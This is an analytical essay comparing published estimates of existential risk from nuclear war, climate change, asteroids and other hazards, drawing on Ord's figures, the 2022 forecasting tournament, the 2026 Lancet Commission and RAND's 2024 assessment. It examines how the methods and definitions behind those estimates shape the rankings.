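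The figure also depends on what Ord means by collapse, which is a world with no civilisation at all, like the world of 15,000 years ago. He finds it hard to see how nuclear war could cause that, and he points out that civilisation arose independently more than five times. Wiblin replied that the industrial revolution happened only once. If losing industry for good would also destroy most of humanity's potential, the risk from nuclear war could be higher than Ord's figure. Ord said that opinions about recovery range from a 99.9% chance that survivors would rebuild to a 90% chance that they would not.

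### Why climate change ties with nuclear war

Ord began his research expecting to show that climate change could hardly be an existential risk, but this proved harder than he had thought. He found a good paper in *Nature* that ruled out a runaway greenhouse, but scientists were less sure that a moist greenhouse, which could add about 40°C, could be ruled out. He also looked at methane trapped in ice-like deposits on the sea floor, which hold about 5 trillion tonnes of carbon. Models suggest that burning fossil fuels containing that much carbon would cause 9 to 13°C of warming. Scientists expect the deposits to stay mostly in place or to leak over many centuries, but Ord found no firm upper limit on the release.

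Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he knew of no effect of warming that could plausibly cause extinction or permanent collapse. In the models he looked at, large areas still seemed habitable with up to about 20°C of warming, and he argued that a planet with a third of the Earth's land could still support a civilisation. He said his 1 in 1,000 estimate came mainly from the chance of a mechanism nobody has found. With the climate changing so fast, he thinks it would be foolish to be confident that scientists have listed every possible consequence.

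Ord's equal estimates for nuclear war and climate change therefore rest largely on guesses about what science has missed. His guess for nuclear war applies only if a full-scale war happens, which he thinks has a 1 in 20 chance. Warming is already under way, so his 1 in 1,000 estimate for it is an average over mild and extreme outcomes. If all of the danger came from a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming, his estimate would imply that extreme warming has a 1 in 50 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the same as a full-scale nuclear war.

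Researchers overlooked nuclear winter for decades, which is good evidence that they can miss a major effect. It is weaker evidence that a missed effect would end humanity, because Ord doubts that nuclear winter would. Few people were looking for such effects before the 1980s, whereas thousands of scientists study the climate today. Not many of them study extreme warming, however, and Ord wants more research on it, including open-ended searches for new mechanisms.

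### Which row should carry a war that warming helps to cause

Suppose that warming raises the chance of a major nuclear war this century from 10% to 15%, and that such a war has a 1% chance of being existential. Without warming, the existential risk from nuclear war is 10% × 1%, or 0.10%. With warming, it is 15% × 1%, or 0.15%. Warming adds 0.05 percentage points of existential risk, or 1 in 2,000.

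The table below shows three ways to place that 1 in 2,000 in a ranking. It includes Ord's 0.10% estimate of the direct risk from climate change.

| Rule | Climate change | Nuclear war | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count the war under the weapons that kill people | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.25% |
| Count the added risk under warming | 0.15% | 0.10% | 0.25% |
| Score each hazard by how much risk would vanish without it | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.30% |

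Nuclear war ranks highest under the first rule, climate change ranks highest under the second, and they tie under the third, even though the underlying risks don't change. The last sum is too high because it counts the 0.05% twice.

Ord's table comes closest to the first rule. His 5% is the chance of a full-scale war in the world he expects, so it should already include wars that warming helps cause. Adding 1 in 2,000 to his climate row would count those wars twice unless the nuclear row were reduced by the same amount.

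Either of the first two rules works for calculating the total risk. Scoring each hazard by how much risk would disappear without it is more useful for deciding what to work on, because it measures what people would gain by removing the hazard.

Ord guesses that removing any chance of a great-power war this century would cut total existential risk by about a tenth, or roughly 1 in 60 in absolute terms. He guessed 0.1% to 1% for climate change as a risk factor, so his figure for great-power war is about 2 to 17 times higher. The war figure covers more than nuclear war, since it includes the weapons that rivals build and the cooperation they lose even if they never fight.

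Most of the indirect risk from climate change may not involve nuclear war. Ord suggested that the strain a typical amount of warming puts on governments might raise the largest risks in his table by about a tenth. On his figures, that would add about 1.2 percentage points, slightly more than the top of his range and 24 times the amount in the worked example. He offered this as a sketch and said he would like others to test it.

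Like other critics, Cremer and Kemp object in *Democratising Risk* to assessing one threat at a time. The worked example supports part of their objection, because the ranking depends on how the risks are counted.

### Objections to the estimates

Aird was surprised that Ord put the risk from other environmental damage as high as that from nuclear war or climate change, and ten times as high as that from natural pandemics. He suspected that the figure was too high, though he said he had no real argument for this and had spent little time on the question. Some evidence in Ord's book supports Aird's suspicion, including a cited estimate that losing every pollinator would reduce world crop production by only 3 to 8%. If Aird is right, the environment's apparent lead over nuclear war mostly disappears.

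The philosopher David Thorstad argues in a series of blog posts that people in the effective altruism movement, to which Ord belongs, exaggerate existential risks. His first case is Ord's climate figure, which he compares with John Halstead's much longer review, the source of the sceptics' figure of 1 in 100,000 for the direct risk. Ord's figure is 100 times higher and covers only a century, whereas Halstead's covers all time.

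One reply to Thorstad was that Ord had started from a general expectation about how likely humanity is to die out and adjusted it, rather than trying to model scenarios. Another was that Ord's figure covers permanent collapse as well as extinction. The second reply narrows the gap, because Halstead's upper figure for the indirect existential risk matches Ord's 1 in 1,000, although Halstead's best guess was far lower. The first reply explains where Ord's number came from but gives little reason to prefer it. Someone who takes unknown mechanisms just as seriously could choose 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and no observation so far would show which estimate was closer.

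*Existential Change* argues that "potential" in definitions like Ord's is too vague to settle whether climate change is an existential risk. It adds that some writers instead answer an easier question, such as whether warming would make the Earth uninhabitable. Ord's interview with Wiblin and Koehler illustrates the difficulty. They asked whether a hotter Earth that could feed only a billion people might permanently limit what humanity could achieve. Ord doubted that the limit would be large, but agreed that losing half of humanity's potential would be half as bad as an outright existential catastrophe. His table has no row for partial losses, which slow environmental damage seems more likely than an asteroid to cause.

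Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risks on the EA Forum, has produced two very different sets of estimates. In about 2023 he combined forecasts of how many people various catastrophes might kill this century with guesses about whether the survivors would die out. He got a 0.3% chance of extinction from nuclear war, three times Ord's figure for existential catastrophe, and 0.01% from climate change, a tenth of Ord's. His estimate for nuclear war is 28 times his estimate for climate change. Oddly, more than a sixth of the nuclear estimate comes from wars that kill less than 10% of humanity.

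By 2024 Grilo had moved far in the other direction. Commenting on the EA Forum version of *The Precipice Revisited*, a later talk by Ord, he put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion a year, or 1 in 1.7 billion per century. He called this 843,000 times lower than Ord's estimate, but he was comparing it with only half of Ord's 1 in 1,000. Compared with the full figure, it is about 1.7 million times lower. He now assumed a one-in-a-million chance of everyone dying if the world could not grow enough food. In his earlier model, the survivors of a nuclear war that killed more than 95% of humanity had a 43% chance of dying out.

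Grilo also fitted a curve to the deadliest years of war between 1400 and 2000 and extended it to a war that kills everyone. Using the 33 worst years, he got a chance of about 1 in 6 billion a year. Another commenter replied that so few data points cannot determine the shape of the curve that far out, and that Grilo had not allowed enough for the chance that his model was wrong. If a reader gives 99% weight to Grilo's figure and 1% to Ord's, the average is about 1 in 100,000 per century, some 17,000 times higher than Grilo's figure alone.

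Grilo answered that a model deserves less weight if it predicts a risk that the history of war makes unlikely. That is a fair point about ordinary wars. But nuclear weapons did not exist for most of the period he used, and the main danger to survivors of a nuclear war would be years of failed harvests across the world, which no war in that period caused.

He also argues that existential risk is low because another intelligent species might evolve if humans died out in a nuclear winter. He assumes that this would take 132 million years on average, twice the time since the Chicxulub impact, and that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. The chance that no such species appears is then e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%. The average is based on a single case, which people can observe only because an intelligent species did evolve. The argument also does not address existential risk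 as Ord defines it, because that definition concerns humanity's potential, which a new species would not restore.

### What Ord has changed since 2020

Ord said in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, that the risk from climate change had gone down and the risk from nuclear war had gone up. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, mostly to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed that much.

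Ord lowered his estimate of the climate risk for two reasons, both of which the sceptics also gave. First, emissions are now heading for somewhere between the two lowest of the four standard pathways, well below the highest, on which many of the direst predictions depend. Second, the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide has narrowed to 2.5 to 4°C. When he wrote the book, it was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance of more. The chance of more than 5°C is now only 5%, and much of the existential risk he had estimated came from the hottest possibilities. Ord noted that people made the future safer by cutting emissions, whereas the research on carbon dioxide showed that the danger had been smaller all along.

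On nuclear war, he cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the likely end of the last major arms control treaty between Russia and the United States, which was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed again. He expected arsenals to grow, perhaps by a lot. This matters to his estimate, which he had kept low partly because there was no known way for existing arsenals to cause extinction. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also left the field.

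A reader of the EA Forum version objected that Ord had not mentioned that the IPCC's recent reports place severe effects at lower temperatures than its 2014 assessment did, in some cases by about a degree. The reader still expected the lower forecasts of warming to matter more. In what appears to be Ord's reply, he called the IPCC change a serious piece of bad news, said that a long run of record heat also worried him, and suggested that "mixed" might be a better summary for climate change. Even with that correction, his later remarks put nuclear war ahead of climate change, by a margin too small to show in his table.

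## The 2022 forecasting tournament and the 2026 Lancet Commission

Ord's table records one person's judgment. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people similar questions and paid them for good answers. In 2026 a commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* drew on some of those answers to rank threats to human health. It placed nuclear war in its top tier and climate change in the tier below, and left asteroids out.

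### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Hadshar outlined the four stages of deliberation in a post written with the institute. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next combined those teams so that each side had to deal with the other's arguments. Finally, each combined team read another team's reasoning and could change its answers again.

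A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* why an ordinary forecasting tournament would not work for such risks. Someone who predicts an election finds out within weeks whether she was right, and the organisers can pay her accordingly. Feedback on existential risk forecasts comes slowly, and it is hard to find earlier events that would show whose forecasts are more accurate. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to receive payment for having predicted it.

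The institute therefore tried other rewards for long-range questions. Its announcement of the results, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, describes bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. If careful people with the same evidence tend to reach similar answers, someone who predicts those answers well has probably understood the evidence. But this method cannot catch a mistake everyone shares, such as overlooking some way for ecosystems to fail, because forecasters who made the same mistake would do best.

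People who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower chances of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is only weak evidence that the lower figures are right. People tend to assume that others think roughly as they do, so anyone with an unusual view will predict others' forecasts badly, even if that view is correct.

### The forecasts for 2100

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts. The experts in the nuclear rows are nuclear specialists.

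| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The Forecasting Research Institute noted that the two groups' estimates differed by fewer percentage points on nuclear war than on any other risk. But their estimates of the risk of nuclear extinction differed by a factor of more than seven, about the same as for extinction caused by AI.

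Dividing each group's median probability of nuclear extinction by its median probability of nuclear catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone. That chance is about 1 in 54 for the superforecasters and 1 in 15 for the experts. Both are higher than the 1 in 100 used for the last step of the illustrative nuclear chain, even though that step began with more than half of humanity dead and included permanent collapse. They are also hard to reconcile with the famine models, in which at least a billion people still have food two years after the largest war. A commenter on the institute's announcement had read the participants' reasons and thought they had considered the right things but arrived at too high a number. He pointed out that the experts' 0.55% is 5.5 times Ord's figure, even though Ord's covers permanent collapse as well as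 extinction.

Individual answers differed much more than the medians. Ten people put the chance of nuclear extinction at exactly zero. Among the rest, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about 1 in 140,000 to 1 in 25.

The organisers also asked about non-human causes other than disease, such as asteroids, comets and volcanoes. The median answer, again excluding zeros, was about a 1 in 20,000 chance that these would cause extinction by 2100, compared with 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. One participant's answer of 50% accounts for about two-thirds of the mean, which is a good reason to use medians here.

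The 1 in 3 million chance of a 10 km impact could account for only a small fraction of even a 1 in 20,000 risk. Volcanoes or unidentified causes would have to make up nearly all of the difference. A risk of 1 in 20,000 is still below the limit of about 1 in 8,700 per century inferred from the survival record of the genus *Homo*.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. Commenters disagreed about whether the odds format or the accompanying examples of rare events caused the difference. One of the institute's employees, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities.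 He added that researchers have hardly studied forecasts of very unlikely events. The tournament's median estimate for nuclear war was 20 times that for natural causes, so even a small fraction of the effect seen in the public would matter to this comparison if it changed one answer more than the other.

About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts were also hard to recruit, and 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another commenter suspected that the experts who volunteered were unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that humanity might soon die out. That could explain some of the gap between 1% and 6%, but nobody tested the participants' personalities.

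Few people changed their minds, despite the bonuses for persuasion. Several participants blamed having to argue through written comments. One recalled that his team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. The participants still disagreed after four months, but better conversations might have changed more minds.

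Participants who gave high estimates for one hazard tended to give high estimates for the others too. Each estimate may therefore partly reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is, which makes the absolute levels less trustworthy. The ranking is less affected, because a pessimistic outlook can raise every estimate without changing their order.

### Climate change had no catastrophe question

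The tournament's climate questions were about temperature, the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the removal of carbon dioxide from the air, and solar and wind power. The organisers did not ask how likely climate change was to cause a catastrophe or extinction, nor did they ask about the decline of ecosystems. When a reader of the announcement wondered where man-made warming ranked, another reader could only point him to a different organisation's article.

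Any danger that forecasters saw in warming could still affect their answers about "any cause". The superforecasters' medians for extinction through AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens add up to about 0.46%, less than half of their 1% median for any cause. This gap may not reflect other dangers at all, because the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total. For example, if three forecasters each expect a 3% chance of extinction, one entirely from AI, one entirely from war and one entirely from disease, the median total is 3% but the median for each cause is zero.

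The tournament's definition of catastrophe, more than 800 million deaths in five years, would have excluded most environmental decline anyway. If failing harvests and heat killed an extra 100 million people every year, well over the number who now die each year from all causes, the five-year toll would be 500 million, which is below the threshold. After 30 years, 3 billion people would have died without the definition ever being met.

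Most deaths from a nuclear famine would come within about two years of the war, well inside the five-year limit. Environmental damage would fit the limit only if it came as a sudden shock, such as several consecutive failed harvests across the main grain regions. If warming led to a nuclear war, the deaths would count under the nuclear question.

The extinction question also excluded permanent collapse, so the 1% and 6% figures cover only part of what Ord tried to estimate. Environmental damage seems more likely to help cause such a collapse than to kill everyone.

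### How the short-range forecasts turned out

Participants answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. These questions covered weapons, energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The institute scored the forecasts on them in a report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Experts answering questions in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's summary of that report. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an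 advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

Both groups were too optimistic about clean technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000. This error matters very little for the climate, because even 600,000 tonnes is only about 1/60,000 of the carbon dioxide released each year. Both groups also underestimated AI, which reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening so early, and the experts 8.6%.

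Accuracy on the 38 short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's views on any of the long-term risks. The institute had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust, but so far a reader cannot use the scores to choose between a 1% and a 6% chance of extinction. More questions close in 2030, including ones about global temperature and deaths from nuclear weapons.

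It may never be possible to test the extinction forecasts usefully. The superforecasters gave a 99.93% chance that nuclear war would not cause extinction by 2100, and the experts gave 99.45%. If humanity survives until then, that will be only slight evidence in the superforecasters' favour, because both groups expected it and their probabilities differ by about half a percentage point.

### The Lancet Commission

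*The Lancet* announced its Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health in December 2022. The chairs were Natalia Kanem, who then led the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle. IHME's early list of threats (2022) included climate change, pandemics, conflict, ageing populations and high body mass index.

The commissioners launched their report in Berlin on 11 October 2026. They sorted threats into a pyramid with three levels, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. The top level contains threats that could cause human extinction by 2100. The middle level contains major catastrophic threats, each of which would cause the loss of more than a billion years of healthy life by then, and the bottom level contains everything else that harms health.

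Only nuclear war, with the famine that would follow, and the malicious use of AI were ranked at the top. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) quotes the report's description of both as having "extinction potential" despite their low probability. According to a *Lancet* editorial quoted in *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026), either "would inflict an apocalypse on humanity".

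The Commission had no past cases to calculate these probabilities from. Anderson traced its figures to the 2022 tournament, including the superforecasters' 0.4% chance of extinction through AI and the AI experts' 3%. The Commission's top tier therefore doesn't independently support the tournament's forecasts, because both rely on many of the same people's guesses. The Commission could not have taken an extinction figure for climate change from the tournament, because nobody there was asked for one. Climate change might have missed the top tier even with a figure, but the tournament provides no evidence either way.

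### Counting years of healthy life

The Commission compared threats in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. Health economists use them to put death and illness on one scale:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (years lived with an illness × its severity)

One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. A woman who dies at 50 when she could have expected to reach 88 adds 38 DALYs to the total. Years lived with an illness are multiplied by its severity, which runs from 0, for full health, to 1, for a state as bad as death. A man who lives for 20 years with an illness of severity 0.2 therefore adds 4. Covid-19 caused about 500 million DALYs.

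For each threat, the commissioners modelled a plausible best and a plausible worst future between 2025 and 2100. They ranked threats by the difference:

avoidable DALYs = DALYs in the worst future − DALYs in the best future

Infosalus' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) gives the results for six of the 17 threats.

| Threat | Avoidable DALYs, 2025 to 2100 |
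| --- | --- |
| Obesity | 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear war | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |

Obesity comes first because it harms a very large number of people every year and governments could prevent much of that harm. The category is also broad, including poor diet and lack of exercise. Kanem said at the launch that the Commission had deliberately defined threats inclusively, as the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still change. The order makes sense as a ranking of where health policy could save the most years of life, but not as a ranking of which threats are most likely to end humanity.

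The nuclear figure is an expected value, which multiplies the harm a war would do by the chance of the war. The Commission estimated that preventing nuclear conflict would avoid about 133 million deaths. A 1 in 40 chance of a war that starved 5.3 billion people would give almost exactly the same number of expected deaths, so the estimate is not a forecast of how many people a war would kill. The total of 9.35 billion DALYs is about 70 per death, more years than most people have left to live, so it presumably also includes hunger and illness among survivors.

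### What extinction is worth in DALYs

If extinction killed 9 billion people who would each have had another 50 healthy years on average, the loss would be 450 billion DALYs. The superforecasters' 0.074% chance of nuclear extinction would then add about 330 million DALYs to the expected total, or 4% of the Commission's nuclear figure. The experts' 0.55% chance would account for about a quarter of that figure. By either estimate, most of the figure comes from wars that humanity would survive.

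On the same assumptions, the avoidable harm from obesity equals a 1 in 20 chance that everyone dies. Philosophers such as Ord would reject that equivalence because they think most of what extinction would destroy is the lives of people not yet born. DALYs measure losses to people who exist. In the Commission's projections, slower population growth is even one of the ways education reduces the burden of disease, since a smaller population has fewer people to fall ill.

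Taken literally, this would count extinction as having a benefit. Dockrill reports that the Commission expects disease and injury to cause 246 billion DALYs between 2025 and 2100, or about 3.3 billion a year. If everyone died in 2050, about 160 billion of those would not occur. Nobody on the Commission argued that this would be good, and the separate top tier avoids the problem by including extinction threats regardless of their DALY totals. Ranked by DALYs alone, nuclear war would be no higher than fifth.

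### Why asteroids are missing

The Commission accepted that an asteroid or a supervolcano could in theory cause human extinction, but judged both too unlikely to matter before 2100. It also left out mirror life, microbes built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to estimate the danger.

For asteroids, the decision holds up by a wide margin. The chance of an impact by an object more than 1 km across is about 1 in 160,000 over the Commission's 75 years. If the impact killed a quarter of 9 billion people, each with 50 healthy years left, the expected loss would be about 700,000 DALYs, less than a thousandth of the billion needed for the second tier. Even if every such impact killed everyone, the expected loss would be under 3 million.

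Changing the end date would not help much, because the risk from asteroids hardly varies from one century to the next. A period ten times as long would raise the expected loss about tenfold but still leave it far below a billion.

### How the measure treats climate change

The figure for climate change is the difference in harm between about 1.8°C and 4.4°C of warming. Unlike the nuclear figure, it does not seem to be reduced to reflect how unlikely the worse outcome is. Current policies point to only about 2.8°C. If harm rose in proportion to temperature, the difference between 1.8°C and 2.8°C would be about 0.7 billion DALYs. That would put climate change below the second tier, which Dockrill describes as threats with more than a billion avoidable DALYs.

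However, the estimate would be higher if it covered more kinds of harm. According to Infosalus, it includes only direct harm that researchers can already measure, such as extreme heat and air pollution, and leaves out displacement, drought and effects on mental health. Kemp and colleagues think warming could lead to disaster through similar routes. For climate change to reach the nuclear figure, the omitted harm would have to be about four times the harm that the Commission counted.

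Some of warming's effects may also be counted in other rows. If warming makes nuclear war 10% more likely, it causes about 0.85 billion of the nuclear DALYs, and adding these to the climate figure would raise it by almost half. Air pollution and childhood malnutrition are separate entries among the 17, and the loss of ecosystems has no entry. Cribb (2026) writes in *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* that the Commission thought the effects of plastics, pesticides and heavy metals were too poorly measured to forecast. The climate row therefore does not measure environmental degradation as a whole.

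The cut-off at 2100 matters more for climate change than for the other hazards, because the hot and cool futures differ little in the next few decades and much more later. Infosalus reports that, without drastic cuts in emissions, health losses will keep accumulating after 2100 and increasingly worsen other threats, such as migration. Cribb goes further and calls climate change a third extinction risk that would arrive in later centuries, but the wording is his own and he gives no probability. Growing health losses are a reason to look beyond 2100, but they do not show that anyone expects extinction.

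The ranking could change if the totals were counted to a later date. If the yearly difference between the two climate futures started at zero in 2025 and grew by the same amount each year, it would have to reach about 50 million DALYs a year by 2100 to produce a total of 1.89 billion. If that growth continued, the total would be 7.6 billion by 2175. The nuclear total, with a constant yearly risk, would only double between 2100 and 2175, to 18.7 billion. Climate change would go from a fifth of the nuclear total to two-fifths, and would overtake it around the year 2400. This would happen sooner if the damage accelerated, and perhaps never if people stopped the warming or adapted to it.

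## The RAND assessment and the dispute over ranking by probability

The Lancet Commission used forecasters' extinction figures because it had no past cases to count. Two years earlier, a team at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, had faced the same problem and chose not to base its comparison on such figures. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence on six hazards for the US Department of Homeland Security, which needed an assessment to comply with the 2022 Act. As Pielke noted, the assessment did not identify climate change as an existential risk.

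### Six hazards and one set of questions

The six hazards were asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes and AI. The RAND team searched for published research and asked the same questions about each hazard: what causes it, what it would do, how good the evidence is, how the risk will change over the next ten years, and what governments could do about it.

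RAND researchers sorted consequences into deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of "human capability", which includes health and people's control over their surroundings. They thought a count of deaths was too narrow a measure, because a disaster that killed relatively few people could still bring civil society to a halt.

These categories suit slow environmental damage better than a count of deaths does. But Willis and colleagues chose to focus on each hazard's direct effects. That leaves out much of the case for ranking climate change highly, because researchers such as Kemp expect its worst effects to come through famine, conflict and the collapse of governments.

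The team gave two reasons for not focusing on probabilities. The first was a lack of evidence. AI is new, supereruptions are rare, and scientists poorly understand the processes that could cause extreme climate change. They argued that structured questioning of experts would not help much when the experts have so little evidence. The second was that the six hazards arise in such different ways that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

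The first reason is the better one. People use probabilities to compare unlike things, as an insurer does with fires and floods. But a figure of 1 in 1,000 looks equally solid whether it comes from counting craters or from a guess. Willis and colleagues had low confidence in anyone's understanding of how a catastrophe might lead to collapse or extinction, or of whether people would recover from a collapse. In the illustrative chain for nuclear war, that last step changed the result by a factor of 1,000.

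### What the RAND team concluded

The table gives their main findings for three of the hazards.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Worst effects | Evidence | Next decade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impacts | A 3 km object about every 10 million years | Possible extinction | Geological record and telescope surveys | Steady or falling risk |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Billions of deaths, possible extinction | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Rising risk |
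| Climate change | About a 1% chance of more than 4°C this century | Deaths, damaged ecosystems, slower growth | Good for near-term temperatures, weak for tipping points | Rising risk |

The interval for a 3 km object is close to the 9 million years implied by the counts of Nesvorný and colleagues. Willis and colleagues go further than most in saying that an object 10 km across would cause human extinction unless people prepared well in advance. Salotti expects some people to survive. Willis and colleagues expect the risk to stay the same or fall, because astronomers are getting better at finding asteroids and engineers have begun to test ways of deflecting them.

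On nuclear war, their summary mentions possible extinction, but their chapter on the subject reports that experts generally consider it unlikely. The chapter also works out what extinction by fallout might require, using the physicist Bernard Feld's 1976 estimate that a one-megaton bomb exploding at ground level would spread lethal fallout over about 2,500 square kilometres. Some 60,000 of these bombs could cover all the land on Earth, though people in good shelters might survive. The world once had about 70,000 warheads, but most were far less powerful than one megaton. The future arms race that worries Ord would therefore have to produce arsenals very different from today's.

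The RAND team expected the nuclear risk to rise because stockpiles were growing again, China might come to match Russia and the United States, and the last major arms control treaty was due to expire in 2026. The team printed a table of published probabilities but did not choose among them. The table lists Ord's figure as 0.01%, a tenth of the 0.1% (1 in 1,000) in his book.

For climate change, they tested the evidence against a threshold of 2 billion deaths, a quarter of humanity. The higher of two projections they cite is 529,000 extra deaths a year by 2050. A century at that rate would kill 53 million people, less than 3% of the threshold. They found no study suggesting that a single event could kill 2 billion people, and no evidence of an indirect route to that many deaths, such as a collapse of the world's food supply. But according to Kemp and colleagues, hardly anyone has studied such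 routes, so the lack of evidence for them is only weak evidence against them.

Their 1% chance of more than 4°C of warming is also lower than the estimate of about 5% under current policies, perhaps because it reflects national pledges as well as current policies. They still expected the climate risk to rise over the decade, because clean energy and adaptation would take time to outweigh continuing emissions.

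Whether a risk is rising or falling does not show how it ranks against other risks. The risk from nuclear war could double or halve in ten years and still be far above the risk from asteroids. Willis and colleagues also concluded that global catastrophic risk as a whole is increasing. That conclusion depends on a rough judgment that any fall in the asteroid risk is too small to offset increases elsewhere.

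### Ten ways to get a number

Most researchers in the field do publish probabilities. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) collected 67 such claims about 13 kinds of hazard and compared ten methods, including some that nobody had yet applied to existential risk. About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument.

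They informally rated each method from very low to high on four criteria: rigour (how well it uses the limited evidence), how well it handles uncertainty, accessibility (whether a small research group could use it) and utility (whether its results help people set policy and explain risks). The table shows the methods that researchers have applied to impacts, nuclear war or climate change.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility | Applied to |
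| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple models and past frequencies | Low | Low | High | Low | Impacts, nuclear war |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Nuclear war |
| Adapted large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High | Impacts, climate change |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low | All three |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Nuclear war |
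| Structured questioning of experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium | Nuclear war |

The first method works best for impacts, because astronomers have a long record to count. A short record can still mislead. If an asteroid of a given size had a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there would be a 67% chance of no hit in a century, and someone who counted only hits might put the risk at zero. Counting near misses as well would correct this.

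For nuclear war, researchers have to break the event into parts. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards through the failures that could cause it, such as a false alarm and an officer who believes it. The analyst multiplies the chances of failures that must all happen and adds the chances of alternative routes. The mathematician Martin Hellman used a simpler version, a single chain of events. He multiplied the chances of four successive events, starting with an incident that might lead to a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis and ending with full-scale nuclear war. Beard and colleagues criticise him for openly choosing evidence that would not make him look alarmist. They also describe two research groups that used the same simple model to assess the risk of a pandemic caused by laboratory research on influenza and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

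Large scientific models get the best ratings, but for climate change those ratings apply to only part of the problem, because the models can estimate the chance of 5°C of warming but do not estimate the chance that governments would survive it. Beard and colleagues add that most such models were not built for catastrophes, so an extreme result may indicate either a real danger or a failure of the model.

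Climate change is the only environmental hazard that the review matches with any of these methods. There is no long record of global ecosystem collapses to count, and soil loss has no single failure from which to draw a fault tree. Structured questioning of experts could fill part of the gap. In the Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons, and answer again. Beard and colleagues thought the field should use such methods much more. The 2022 tournament did something similar on a large scale, but its questions did not cover the probability of catastrophe from climate change or ecological decline.

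### A probability of what?

Estimates of existential risk often give a probability without a measure of severity, whereas seismologists give an earthquake's magnitude along with its chance. Beard and colleagues reviewed only the probability of hazards, and they warned that some of the claims concerned extinction, some concerned lesser catastrophes, and some did not specify a severity.

Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replied that the probability cannot be separated from the severity of the events that might lead to such a catastrophe. The relationship can be written as a sum over every level of severity:

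chance of existential catastrophe = sum of (chance of an event that severe × chance that such an event proves existential)

The first factor is a poor measure of existential risk without the second. For example, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) quotes a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of an "extinction-level" asteroid impact. That is roughly the yearly chance that a 3 km object hits the Earth. The National Academies linked objects of that size to a global catastrophe, not to extinction. Objects of 10 km hit about a tenth as often.

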